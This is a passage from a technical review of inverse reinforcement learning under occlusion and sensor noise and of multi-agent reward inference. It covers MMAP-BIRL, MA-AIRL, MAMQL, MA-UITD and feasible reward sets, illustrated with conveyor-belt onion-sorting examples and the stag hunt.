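Suresh (the Sengadu Suresh of the dissertation) and Doshi (2021) present MMAP-BIRL in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*. The method builds on Bayesian IRL, which starts with a prior distribution over reward weights and updates it using the demonstrations. MMAP-BIRL searches for the weights with the highest posterior probability after summing over everything the hidden steps could have contained.

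It also includes a sensor model, C(ℓ | s, a), which is the probability that the recording pipeline outputs label ℓ when the worker is in state s and takes action a. Take a trajectory of three steps with no label for the second. Its likelihood is

P(ℓ¹, ℓ³ | θ) = Σ ρ(s¹) π(a¹ | s¹) C(ℓ¹ | s¹, a¹) × T(s¹, a¹, s²) π(a² | s²) × T(s², a², s³) π(a³ | s³) C(ℓ³ | s³, a³)

where the sum runs over all possible states and actions at all three steps. The second step has no C factor because it has no label. If the labels are always right, the states and actions at steps one and three are certain, and only the missing pair remains to sum over:

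P = ρ(s¹) π(a¹ | s¹) × [Σ T(s¹, a¹, s²) π(a² | s²) T(s², a², s³)] × π(a³ | s³)

In the ten-onion example, let p be the probability of binning a bad onion. A hidden step multiplies the likelihood by p + (1 − p) = 1 if nothing shows where the onion went, and by p if later frames show that it isn't on the belt. The likelihood peaks at 5/6 in the first case and 9/10 in the second, the same values that EM gives.

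The sensor model matters even when no step is missing. Suppose that half the onions are bad, a worker sorts them all perfectly, and the detector misjudges 30% of them. The worker then bins only 70% of the onions that the detector labels bad. Without a sensor model, IRL infers that the worker doesn't mind leaving bad onions on the belt. With the correct sensor model, it recovers the perfect sorting. But if the model sets the error rate at 20%, the worker would appear to misplace one onion in six. Suresh and Doshi assume that the learner knows the sensor model, but in practice they had to estimate it.

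MMAP-BIRL draws initial weights from the prior and improves them by gradient ascent, re-solving the MDP as the weights change. To shorten the sum over hidden steps, it searches forward from the last visible step before a gap and backward from the first one after it, and keeps only completions that connect the two. In the worst case, the computation still grows exponentially with the length of the gap. Suresh and Doshi criticise EM for getting stuck in local optima, but gradient ascent can get stuck too, because a likelihood that sums over hidden steps can have several peaks.

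### How well MMAP-BIRL worked

The first test simulated a drone watching a fugitive cross a four-by-four grid, partly under forest cover. The fugitive wants to reach one square and avoid two others. Suresh and Doshi hid between 10% and 40% of the steps, with sensor noise of 0% or 30%. In separate runs, they hid nothing and varied the noise from 20% to 45%. They compared MMAP-BIRL with EM, to which they added the same sensor model. The dissertation also includes a Bayesian method that ignores both noise and gaps.

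Each method's score was its inverse learning error, the difference in value between the expert's policy and the learned one, summed over all states. Error rose with noise and occlusion for every method, but least for MMAP-BIRL. EM was slightly faster on this small problem.

The learned reward was less accurate than the behaviour might suggest. With 30% noise and four of 15 steps hidden in each of ten trajectories, MMAP-BIRL learned weights of −0.72 and −0.84 for the two squares to avoid and 0.69 for the goal. The true weights were −0.5, −1 and 0.1. The learned weights have the right signs and order, but they overvalue the goal relative to the penalties: it is worth about four-fifths of the larger penalty, when it should be worth a tenth.

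In the second test, one person sorted onions in front of one camera. The model had 48 states, five actions and six reward features, such as "bad onion placed in bin". Suresh and Doshi recorded 12 trajectories and estimated the noise at about 30%. Passers-by hid an average of only four steps out of 135 in each trajectory, so the researchers deleted states at random to simulate heavier occlusion. MMAP-BIRL again had the lowest error, and it ran more than ten times as fast as EM. But nobody knows a human sorter's true reward, so the error score depends on the reward the researchers treat as true.

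A robot arm then sorted 50 artificial onions with each learned policy.

| | MMAP-BIRL | EM |
|---|---|---|
| Bad onions in the bin | 23 | 16 |
| Good onions in the bin | 2 | 10 |
| Good onions left on the belt | 18 | 15 |
| Bad onions left on the belt | 7 | 9 |
| Precision (share of binned onions that were bad) | 92% | 62% |
| Recall (share of bad onions that were binned) | 77% | 64% |

In a sample of this size, chance would not easily produce the difference in precision, but it could easily produce the difference in recall. The two runs also used different mixes of onions, with 30 bad ones in the first and 25 in the second.

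Random deletion is a mild form of occlusion because it scatters the gaps, so most hidden steps have visible neighbours, and it is no more likely to hide important moments than unimportant ones. Every test also involved a single expert. Sengadu Suresh lists the extension to human-robot teams as future work.

### Watching two robots from a doorway

Bogert and Doshi (2014), in *Multi-Robot Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Occlusion with Interactions*, had already studied demonstrators that get in each other's way. Two robots patrol a hallway while a third watches from a side room. The watcher has to learn how they move, predict where they will be, and reach a goal without being seen. When the patrollers meet in the narrow hallway, they have to coordinate. For instance, one may stop while the other goes around it.

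The researchers gave each patroller its own MDP and its own reward, and modelled each meeting as a small game whose equilibria are the ways the patrollers can get past each other. If the watcher doesn't see a meeting, it simulates the patrols under each equilibrium and gives more weight to those whose simulated movements better match what it saw. It learns the rewards using only the visible part of the hallway.

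In simulation, the watcher predicted the patrollers' actions significantly better with the game than without it. Without the game, its accuracy gradually fell as it saw more of the hallway, and with a full view it was no better than with a 10% view. A wider view included more meetings between the patrollers, which a model of two independent robots can't explain. In a human-robot team, better cameras likewise won't help a learner that has no model of how the workers affect each other.

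In trials with physical robots, the watcher could see about 10% of the hallway, and its success rate rose to about 60% with longer observation. This was not significantly different from the simulation results. However, the researchers wrote the payoffs for the meetings by hand, so the method learned only each patroller's reward between meetings. A robot joining a sorting team most needs to learn its teammates' rewards when they meet.

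Later papers relaxed other assumptions. Bogert and Doshi's *Toward Estimating Others' Transition Models Under Occlusion for Multi-Robot IRL* (2015) no longer required the learner to know how often the patrollers' actions fail. Their 2017 paper applied EM to the same patrol. Listing every completion for two robots would take too long, so they used Gibbs sampling, which starts from a random completion and repeatedly redraws parts of it, conditional on the rest. Redrawing one robot's state and action together at a single time step worked best, while redrawing larger blocks often exceeded the 25-minute limit when little of the hallway was visible. Arora, Doshi and Banerjee's *I2RL* (2021) developed a version that learns as observations arrive.

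### Why occlusion does more harm in teams

Two people at a conveyor hide each other most when they lean in together, and those moments show how they share the belt. Suppose a recording of 1,000 steps contains 50 moments when both workers might reach for the same onion. In 45 of them one worker holds back, and in five both reach. Overlapping arms hide four of the five double reaches and five of the other 45 moments. The recording is still more than 99% complete, but a learner that drops the hidden steps is left with one double reach in 41 moments, about 2% instead of 10%, so it will infer a collision penalty that is too high. If the same number of steps had gone missing at random, the learner would probably have lost at most one of these moments.

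Filling in the gaps is also harder. A hidden step has up to 576 possibilities if one sorter is hidden and up to 331,776 if both are. The neighbouring frames rule out most of these, but they may not show whether two hands touched.

A hidden step can itself be evidence. In the patrol, a robot the watcher can't see must be in a part of the hallway that is out of view, and the 2017 method considers only those locations. At the conveyor, a blocked view makes it more likely that both workers were leaning in. MMAP-BIRL has no term for the probability that a view is blocked in a given state, so a team version would need to add one.

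The closest later work comes from game theory. *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations* (2021) estimates the hidden states and the players' objectives together. In simulations, this was more robust to noise than reconstructing the states first and then learning from them, as a pipeline does when it treats SA-Net's labels as correct. Li, Chiu and colleagues extended the approach to incomplete trajectories and to players who keep reacting to the current state in *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations and Incomplete Trajectories* (2023). Both papers infer a separate objective for each player, and there still seems to be no published method that learns a team's common reward from a recording with gaps and noise. Sengadu Suresh warns that noisy demonstrations can disrupt the adversarial method used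 for the two-person sorting data, so that it might learn a reward that makes the recording errors look optimal.

Benac and colleagues check a recording for missing information. They fit an ordinary reward to the data, then find the smallest adjustments to it for each trajectory that make the recorded actions look nearly optimal. Large adjustments suggest that the experts may have known something missing from the data, provided that they were acting near-optimally. The method can't recover the missing information, and it models one decision-maker at a time.

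Preventing the gaps may be easier. *MVSA-Net* (2023) extends SA-Net to several cameras that film the same person, with an extra network that learns how to combine the views. The sorting set-up had two cameras, but each worker's labels came from only one, so when that camera's view was blocked, there was no second view of the worker to use.

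## Turning joint behaviour into rewards

To infer a reward from even a complete recording of a team, the analyst has to assume something about how the demonstrators chose their actions. With a single expert, analysts usually assume that the expert acts optimally, apart from some slips. A team needs a different assumption, because the best action for each member depends on what the others do.

With the conveyor scores used earlier (1 if exactly one worker reaches, 0 if neither does, −5 if both do), reaching is the better action only if the partner reaches less than one time in seven. Judging whether a worker was right to reach therefore requires knowing how often the partner reaches, which in turn depends on how often the worker does.

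### Three models of a demonstrating team

Under joint optimality, the team follows the joint policy with the highest expected common reward, as if one person controlled all the hands. This turns team IRL back into ordinary IRL with a longer list of actions. At the belt, it implies that exactly one worker reaches each time. However, either worker could be the one who reaches, and joint optimality doesn't explain how the pair settles on which. If each worker tossed a coin to decide who should reach, both would reach at once a quarter of the time.

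In a Nash equilibrium, the agents choose separately and none can gain by changing only its own policy. With a common reward, every jointly optimal policy is an equilibrium, because a change that helped one agent would help the whole team. But an equilibrium need not be jointly optimal. If both workers reach with probability 1/7, reaching and holding back have the same expected score for each of them, so neither has a reason to change, even though the team averages 1/7 of a point instead of 1. Yu and colleagues also describe a looser version, the correlated equilibrium, in which agents can coordinate through a shared signal, such as a light above the belt that shows whose turn it is.

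They object that in both kinds of equilibrium, the agents never take a worse action by mistake. If, in equilibrium, one worker always reaches and the other never does, a collision has probability zero, so the model cannot explain a recording that contains even one.

Quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey proposed in 1995, makes room for mistakes. Each agent favours actions with a higher expected return but sometimes takes others. If the partner reaches with probability q, a worker reaches with probability p, where

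log [p / (1 − p)] = λ(1 − 7q)

Here 1 − 7q is the expected gain from reaching instead of holding back, and λ sets how reliably the worker picks the better action. The equation must hold for both workers at once, and with λ = 1 it can do so in three ways. Both workers may reach about 28% of the time, or either one may reach about 70% of the time while the other reaches about 2%. The analyst therefore can't determine which equilibrium the pair was in just by allowing for mistakes.

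### Adversarial IRL with one expert

Fitting any of these models to a large task is hard because it requires a sum over all trajectories. Adversarial training replaces that sum with samples. The idea goes back to generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. A discriminator D estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert, and the policy is rewarded for pairs to which D assigns a high probability. GAIL copies behaviour well but doesn't recover a reward function, because once the policy matches the expert, the optimal discriminator outputs 0.5 for every pair.

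Adversarial IRL (AIRL) avoids this by building the policy's own action probabilities into the discriminator:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)]

The learner already knows π, so the only thing the discriminator has to learn is the function f. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Adjust f so that D separates the expert's pairs from the policy's.
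3. Compute the training signal log D − log(1 − D) for each pair.
4. Improve the policy on that signal with ordinary reinforcement learning.

The two logarithms have the same denominator, which cancels and leaves

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

The average of −log π over the policy's own actions is its entropy. The policy therefore maximises f plus entropy, which is the objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with f as the reward.

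Suppose an expert bins 90% of bad onions and the policy so far bins only half of them. A discriminator that has learned f = log 0.9 for binning and f = log 0.1 for returning gives a signal of log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 for binning and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 for returning, so the policy shifts towards binning. When the policy also bins 90%, both signals are zero and D is 0.5, as in GAIL, but f keeps its learned values. These differ by log 9, the advantage of binning that the softmax rule gave earlier for the same behaviour.

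In general, f converges to the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which in the maximum-entropy model equals the advantage, the value of an action relative to the value of the state. Such a reward is tied to the task in which the expert worked and may not transfer to a different belt. AIRL therefore splits f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The terms in h have the form of potential-based shaping, so they can absorb shaping that would otherwise end up in the reward estimate g. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that g equals the true reward and h equals the value function, each up to a constant. The proof assumes that transitions are deterministic, that the true reward and g both depend only on the state, and that the states are suitably connected. If g may also depend on the action, it can absorb some of the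 shaping.

*Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026), for example, still uses this structure. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) points out that when the conditions of the proof don't hold, adversarial training doesn't guarantee that f matches the true reward. It proposes adding a second loss that pulls f towards the true rewards of the demonstrated actions. Nobody knows these rewards for human demonstrators, and without them the method reduces to ordinary AIRL.

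### One discriminator per agent

Song, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, extended GAIL to several agents by giving each agent its own discriminator. Their method, MA-GAIL, rests on Nash equilibrium, which they write as a set of constraints:

vᵢ(s) ≥ qᵢ(s, aᵢ) for every agent i, state s and action aᵢ

Here vᵢ(s) is agent i's expected return from state s, and qᵢ(s, aᵢ) is its expected return from taking action aᵢ in that state while the others keep to their policies. Relaxing these constraints gives a criterion for choosing rewards. Under a good reward, each expert does better than a replacement would alongside the remaining experts.

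MA-GAIL's theory fits its algorithm only loosely. Song and colleagues assume that each candidate reward has a single equilibrium, but even the belt has more than one. The theory also pairs each learner with expert teammates, who aren't available during training, so the algorithm compares the whole learned team with the whole expert team instead. MA-GAIL ends with policies but no usable reward, because its discriminators' outputs drift towards 0.5, as in GAIL.

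### How MA-AIRL models a team

Yu and colleagues wanted a model that tolerates mistakes and also gives a probability for each joint action. Their method, MA-AIRL, starts from agents who take turns. On its turn, agent i looks at what the others are currently doing and picks a noisy best response:

P(aᵢ | aⱼ) = exp(λrᵢ(aᵢ, aⱼ)) / Σ exp(λrᵢ(aᵢ′, aⱼ))

with the sum running over i's possible actions aᵢ′. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches the best response. At the belt with λ = 1, a worker whose partner is holding back reaches with probability 0.73. If the partner is reaching, the probability is about 0.0025.

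If both workers start by reaching, i almost certainly pulls back on the first turn. On the next, j finds the belt free and keeps reaching with probability 0.73. Over many turns, the share of time the pair spends in each joint action settles to a fixed value, whatever the starting point. Yu and colleagues take this stationary distribution as the joint policy and call it a logistic stochastic best response equilibrium. The turns are a mathematical device for defining the joint policy within a single time step, and the workers still act at the same moment.

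If the reward is common, the stationary distribution has a simple form:

π(aᵢ, aⱼ) = exp(λR(aᵢ, aⱼ)) / Z

where Z is the sum over all joint actions. Hold aⱼ fixed in this formula, rescale so that the probabilities of i's actions add up to one, and the result is i's turn-taking rule. The same works for j. The two rules are compatible, meaning that a single joint distribution contains both. The table compares what this model and the earlier ones imply for the belt.

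| Model | Exactly one reaches | Neither reaches | Both reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint optimality | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nash equilibrium, both with the same habit | 24.5% | 73.5% | 2.0% |
| Quantal response, both with the same habit, λ = 1 | 40.2% | 52.0% | 7.8% |
| Turn-taking responses, λ = 1 | 84.4% | 15.5% | 0.1% |

Separate rewards can make the rules incompatible. Suppose i earns 1 for choosing the same onion as j, while j earns 1 for choosing a different one. With two onions and λ = 1, their choices match 73% of the time just after i's turn but 27% of the time just after j's, and no single distribution can produce both figures. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the procedure still comes close when the rules are learned from a large dataset. A team with a common reward doesn't need that approximation, at least for a single decision.

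For a task with many steps, they work backwards from the last step and replace the immediate reward with a long-run value Qᵢ. They argue that compatibility carries over to Qᵢ, but it may hold only approximately for teammates with different roles, because each agent's Qᵢ includes the entropy of its own future choices. Two agents with the same reward can therefore value the same next state slightly differently.

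### From the joint policy to a reward

The natural way to learn the reward is to maximise the probability of the recorded joint actions, but this probability is hard to compute. It has no general formula when team members have separate rewards. When they share a reward, the formula contains Z, a normalising sum with a term for every joint action in every state, and ten sorters with six actions each have about 60 million joint actions.

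Yu and colleagues therefore replace the joint probability with a product of conditional ones:

π(a | s) ≈ Πᵢ πᵢ(aᵢ | a₋ᵢ, s)

where a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of everyone except i. This is known as a pseudolikelihood. Each factor needs a sum over only one agent's six actions, so ten sorters require 60 terms. The product isn't the true probability, but Yu and colleagues prove that maximising it leads to the same reward as the number of demonstrations grows. The proof assumes that the demonstrators really do follow the turn-taking model and that only one such equilibrium fits their rewards.

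The long-run values inside each factor still involve a sum over trajectories. At this point the AIRL machinery takes over, with one discriminator for each agent:

Dᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / [exp(fᵢ) + qᵢ(aᵢ | s)]

Here qᵢ is agent i's learned policy, and fᵢ is split in the same way into a reward estimate and a shaping term. Each agent gets its own reward estimate, even if the team shares a single reward.

The learned policy qᵢ depends only on the state, although the derivation conditions each agent's choice on what the others are doing. Agents that choose separately can't reproduce the coordination in the turn-taking distribution unless the state indicates whose turn it is. In that distribution, each worker at the belt reaches 42% of the time, with almost no collisions. If they reached independently at that rate, they would collide in 18% of cases.

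Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-UITD*, point out that people and animals who act at the same moment can respond only to a belief about what the others will do, not to what they are doing. A quantal response has this property, and confusing it with turn-taking can badly distort the inferred reward. For example, two workers might follow the quantal response in the table, with true scores of 1 for reaching alone and −5 for a collision. An analyst who fits the turn-taking formula to their behaviour compares how often each outcome occurs, and infers scores of −0.95 for reaching alone and −1.90 for a collision. The workers would seem to dislike reaching, and a collision would seem exactly as bad as two separate reaches. The analyst misses the extra harm from a collision because the workers choose independently, so they collide exactly as often as their individual rates of reaching predict.

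### How well MA-AIRL recovered rewards

Yu and colleagues tested the method on simulated particles that move in a plane. In cooperative navigation, three agents have to cover three landmarks. In cooperative communication, a speaker guides a listener to the right landmark. A third task, keep-away, is competitive. They trained the experts by reinforcement learning on a known reward, then gave the learning algorithms 200 demonstration episodes of 50 steps each, without the reward or any information about which tasks were cooperative.

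In navigation, agents trained with MA-AIRL scored −47.5, compared with −52.8 for MA-GAIL, −43.2 for the experts and −391 for random behaviour. Both methods therefore closed at least 97% of the gap between random and expert scores, and MA-AIRL's remaining gap was about half of MA-GAIL's. In communication, both methods scored almost the same as the experts.

The rewards differed more. Yu and colleagues measured how closely the learned reward tracked the true one across trajectories, using a linear correlation and a rank correlation, which compares only the ordering.

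| Task | Correlation | MA-GAIL | MA-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | Linear | 0.556 | 0.882 |
| Cooperative navigation | Rank | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Cooperative communication | Linear | 0.612 | 0.848 |
| Cooperative communication | Rank | 0.879 | 0.936 |

In navigation, MA-GAIL's linear correlation started high but fell during training, as expected of a discriminator whose output approaches 0.5. MA-AIRL's correlation stayed high. In the cooperative tasks, MA-AIRL also learned similar rewards for each agent despite learning them separately, which suggests that it can infer a shared goal without being given one.

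A learned reward can correlate highly with the true reward and still contain the errors that matter most to a human-robot team. Skilled partners seldom collide, so a reward with the wrong collision penalty would match the true one on nearly everything they do.

The correlations have also been hard to reproduce. In *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic*, Jeon, Barde and colleagues (2020) couldn't match the correlations with their own implementation, and suggested that differences between the two implementations might explain this. They also found that agents could reach expert-level behaviour with a learned reward that had a low correlation with the true one. Correlation may therefore be the wrong test for a robot that only has to work well on the same belt. They also tested the learned reward by training new policies on it from scratch and measuring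 how well those performed.

### Larger teams and varied members

Jeon and colleagues mainly aimed to handle more agents. During training, MA-AIRL uses critics, networks that estimate the long-run return of a joint action, and each critic's input grows with the team. Their method, MA-DAAC, shares one critic among all agents and uses an attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give each teammate. It also reuses old experience instead of discarding it after every update.

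The tests of MA-DAAC used 8, 12 and 16 agents. Half were rovers that could move, and half were towers that couldn't move but had access to their rovers' destinations. MA-DAAC learned much faster than MA-AIRL and MA-GAIL. Team size made little difference to how fast it learned, but policies retrained on its rewards got worse as the team grew. With teams this large, discriminators that received only one agent's observations and actions learned faster than those that received every agent's.

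These agents acted on their own observations instead of the full state, which exposed a conflict with single-agent AIRL. The proof that AIRL recovers the true reward requires a reward that ignores actions. But in the communication task, the speaker observes only the target's colour, which never changes during an episode. A discriminator that receives only this observation gets the same input whatever message the speaker sends, so the speaker can't learn to send the right one. Giving the discriminator everyone's observations solves the problem, because the message then appears in what the listener observes next. But these discriminators learned slowly in large teams. Jeon and colleagues left open how to get a reward that is both scalable and robust.

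*Multi-agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Latent Variables* (Gruver, Song and colleagues, 2020) deals with large groups whose members come and go, such as cars on a motorway. Its method learns one reward function for all agents, with an extra input z that represents how each agent differs from the rest. A separate network estimates z from the agent's trajectory. The drivers share a formula more than a common reward in the sense used here, since each still maximises their own version of it.

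They used real recordings of drivers on German motorways and aircraft near airports. Adding z reduced the average distance between simulated and recorded positions from 5.03 to 4.93 metres for cars, and from 670 to 596 metres for aircraft. The gain for cars is tiny, and nobody knows the drivers' true rewards, so the results are better evidence about prediction than about what the drivers wanted.

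### Getting more from each demonstration

Recording a team takes more effort than recording one person. In *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tian, Qi and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from each recording. If robots are meeting in an open space, rotating the whole scene by 90 degrees, including their movements, gives another valid demonstration. Four rotations and four reflections turn each demonstration into eight. Tian and colleagues add these copies to the data, along with a term in the discriminator's loss that trains the discriminator to classify transformed behaviour as well. Applying this method to MA-AIRL gives S-MA-AIRL.

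Their theory again assumes that the expert team's joint policy is optimal for a single reward. It shows that the added copies never increase a worst-case bound on the error in the set of rewards that fit the data. The algorithm, however, keeps a separate discriminator for each agent.

Tian and colleagues used three simulated tasks: gathering at one point, chasing faster prey, and the Vicsek model, in which particles align their headings. With ten agents, S-MA-AIRL scored −23.1 for gathering and 286.2 for alignment using 300 demonstrations each, and −70.6 for the chase using 1,000. It did better than plain MA-AIRL in all three tasks. In gathering, its score stayed between −23.1 and −29.5 for teams of 5 to 20 agents.

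Tian and colleagues then ran the learned policies on small wheeled robots and measured cumulative distance, where lower is better. When five robots gathered, S-MA-AIRL scored 580.8, 13% lower than MA-AIRL's 668.6. When four robots chased a fifth, it scored 1,023.8, 17% lower than MA-AIRL's 1,237.7. However, they report only one figure per method and task, with no measure of how much the runs varied.

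A conveyor has much less symmetry than an open floor. Any rotation except a full turn would change the belt's direction. Mirroring the demonstrations across the belt's centre line keeps that direction, so it could double the data from two people, but it would also make right-handed workers appear left-handed.

### Learning values instead of training a discriminator

Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, drop the discriminator. Their method, MAMQL, learns how valuable each action is in the long run and works back to the reward. For each agent it learns a value Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ), averaged over what the teammates are likely to do. The agent's policy is a softmax of these values, and training adjusts them to explain the expert's choices. The immediate reward is then the part of the value that the future doesn't account for:

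R̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) − γE[Vᵢ(s′)]

If reaching is worth 5 in total and the expected discounted value of what follows is 4, reaching itself must have earned 1.

This gives an average reward, not the reward of each joint action. With six actions per sorter, each state has 36 unknown rewards but only six equations. MAMQL fits a reward function to these equations and uses regularisation, a built-in preference for some solutions over others, to choose among those that fit. The same difficulty arose earlier with the partner who couldn't see the onion.

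Haynam and colleagues tested MAMQL in three simulations. In Gems, two agents collect gems of their own colour for 1 point each, or purple gems for 6 if both stand on purple gems at the same time. In Overcooked, two cooks make and deliver onion soup. In the third, four cars cross an intersection, gaining 2 points for arriving and losing 4 for crashing.

| Average return | Expert | MA-AIRL | MAMQL |
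|---|---|---|---|
| Gems (per agent) | 14.42 | 2.04 | 13.05 |
| Overcooked | 24.3 | 0.01 | 13.23 |
| Intersection | 1.72 | −1.62 | 1.71 |

MAMQL matched the expert in the intersection task and came close in Gems, but it earned only about half of the expert's return in Overcooked, the task most like a shared workplace. It converged after 4,000 to 13,000 episodes, compared with 100,000 for MA-AIRL. The experts were all trained policies rather than people, and Haynam and colleagues warn that people have biases that a softmax can't represent.

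### Learning from a fixed recording

MAMQL and the adversarial methods all run their policies in a simulator during training. For two people handling onions at a belt, someone would have to build a simulator that models how onions roll and hands move. MA-UITD, the method of Zhang and colleagues, doesn't need a simulator because it learns only from the recording.

The method models each agent's reward as a weighted sum of features of the state the agents arrive in, and learns both the features and the weights. For each action, it also estimates the discounted total of each feature expected afterwards, averaged over the other agents' likely actions. Suppose the features count bad onions binned and collisions, with weights of 1 and −5. If reaching now gives expected totals of 3.1 and 0.2, its value is 3.1 − 5 × 0.2 = 2.1. If holding back gives 2.6 and 0.05, its value is 2.6 − 5 × 0.05 = 2.35,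 so the agent should usually hold back.

Training requires that the recorded actions have higher values than the alternatives and that the expected totals be consistent from one time step to the next. Neither requirement calls for a simulator or a model of the transitions.

The model explicitly includes each agent's beliefs about its teammates. If every agent's beliefs match what the others actually do, the result is a quantal response equilibrium. If each agent instead expects its teammates to reason one step less deeply than it does, the result is level-k reasoning. In practice, Zhang and colleagues assume that beliefs match the behaviour in the recording. A sorter who hasn't noticed that today's batch contains more bad onions would violate this assumption.

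They compared the three methods in simulation. The table shows results for Simple Spread, in which two agents cover two landmarks, and for a version of Gems. They measured the correlations on individual steps in episodes held out from training.

| | Expert | MA-AIRL | MAMQL | MA-UITD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return, Simple Spread | −21.59 | −22.14 | −28.10 | −21.85 |
| Linear reward correlation, Simple Spread | n/a | 0.641 | −0.140 | 0.940 |
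| Rank reward correlation, Simple Spread | n/a | 0.745 | −0.154 | 0.942 |
| Average return, Gems | 3.58 | 0.52 | 2.59 | 2.95 |

MAMQL again beat MA-AIRL in Gems, where the experts collected equal shares of purple and single-colour gems but MA-AIRL's agents collected no purple ones. In Simple Spread, however, MA-AIRL did much better than MAMQL, so the ranking of the older methods depends on the task. MA-UITD's high correlation in Simple Spread is partly due to a good choice of inputs. Its reward network received the distances between agents and landmarks, which are what matter for covering landmarks, although Zhang and colleagues gave the other methods the same information.

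When agents moved continuously instead of choosing from a fixed list of actions, the linear correlation in Simple Spread was 0.83, but the rank correlation was only 0.39. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low rank correlation to the many steps with nearly equal rewards, where a small error can reverse the order.

They also applied the method to pairs of mice that had to go to the same place to get a reward. In each pair, one mouse came to lead and the other to follow. The inferred reward for leaders depended mainly on their own location, while followers' rewards rose sharply when they were close to their partner. These rewards fit the roles, but there were only five pairs and no known reward to check the results against. A follower that didn't know where to go might also stay close to the leader.

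### What the policies see, and who has tested them

| Method | Model of the demonstrators | Policies act on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MA-GAIL (2018) | Nash equilibrium | The state | Simulations |
| MA-AIRL (2019) | Turn-taking noisy responses | The state | Simulations |
| MA-DAAC (2020) | Same as MA-AIRL | Own observations | Simulations |
| Latent-variable AIRL (2020) | Same as MA-AIRL, plus individual differences | The state | Recordings of drivers and aircraft |
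| S-MA-AIRL (2025) | Joint optimality | The state | Simulations and physical robots |
| MAMQL (2025) | Noisy responses to teammates' average behaviour | The state | Simulations |
| MA-UITD (2026) | Noisy responses to beliefs about teammates | The state | Simulations and recordings of mice |

Apart from MA-DAAC, these methods define each agent's policy on the full state, even though some test tasks hide information from one of the agents. In MA-AIRL's communication task, for example, only the speaker knows the target. None of the tests had a learned policy work with a person, although that was Dec-AIRL's aim. In the tests with physical robots, a motion-capture system supplied the state of the environment in real time. Such a system could also track hands and onions at a conveyor, but it couldn't detect whether the person on the other side has judged an onion to be bad.

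## What team demonstrations can and cannot identify

Most of the methods described so far return a single reward, although many others would explain the same recording equally well. The feasible reward set contains every reward under which the observed behaviour counts as rational. Even a learner with unlimited data could not narrow the possibilities beyond this set. Its size depends on what "rational" means, so assuming joint optimality and assuming only an equilibrium can produce different sets for the same team.

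Some of the rewards consistent with the demonstrations are useless. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2025) points out that these rewards always include the zero reward, as they do with one expert. With several agents, they also include rewards that look sensible but describe a different game.

### The stag hunt with altered payoffs

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a version of the stag hunt. Each hunter gets A if both hunt the stag and D if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets C and the hare hunter gets B. In the original game A = 3, D = 1 and B = C = 0, so both hunt the stag in one equilibrium and hares in another.

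Suppose an observer sees both hunters hunt the stag. For this to be an equilibrium, neither can gain by being the only one to switch to hares, so A ≥ B. This does not restrict C or D, which arise only when the partner hunts hares. Freihaut and Ramponi give two other games that fit the observation. The table lists hunter 1's payoff first and includes only equilibria in which neither hunter randomises.

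| | Original | Altered game X | Altered game Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt the stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only hunter 1 hunts the stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Only hunter 2 hunts the stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Both hunt hares | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |
| Equilibria | Both stag; both hares | Both stag | Both stag; either way of splitting up |

Game X has one fewer equilibrium than the original game, because hunting the stag is now the better choice whatever the partner does, while game Y has two more. A robot trained on game Y might settle into hunting hares while its partner hunts the stag, a combination that scores nothing in the original game.

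A learned reward can't mislead in quite this way with one expert, because all the optimal policies for a given reward have the same value, whereas the equilibria of a game can have different values. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore consider a stricter definition, which accepts a reward only if it preserves every equilibrium of the original game. But an observer has usually seen only one equilibrium, and computing even one is intractable in general.

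### What mistakes add

Their practical remedy is to add an entropy term to each agent's reward, which leads to the quantal response equilibrium described earlier. How often the agents choose each action then carries information about the payoffs.

In their example, hunter 1 is less reliable (λ = 0.5) and hunts the stag about 78% of the time. Hunter 2 (λ = 1) does so about 89% of the time. Each hunter's expected gain from choosing the stag must equal the log-odds of that choice divided by λ, which gives one equation per hunter:

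0.89(A − B) − 0.11(D − C) = 2.58

0.78(A − B) − 0.22(D − C) = 2.14

The solution is A − B ≈ 3 and D − C ≈ 1. This excludes both altered games, where D is smaller than C.

The demonstrations don't determine the four payoffs. Adding 5 to both C and D, the payoffs when the partner hunts hares, doesn't change the equations, because a bonus that depends only on what the partner does can't affect a hunter's choice. But with C = 5 and D = 6, two hunters who both chose hares would get twice what they get from the stag.

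If the hunters share a reward, they must score the same when they split up, so B = C. The equations then imply that A is 3 above the score for splitting up and D is 1 above it, which determines every difference that matters. The calculation also requires each hunter's λ, and the hunters must differ, because two hunters with identical habits would give the same equation twice.

Larger problems leave more open. Freihaut and Ramponi show that an agent's policy reveals only average rewards, the same limit that MAMQL met:

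Σ ν(b | s) R(s, a, b) = (1/λ) log μ(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

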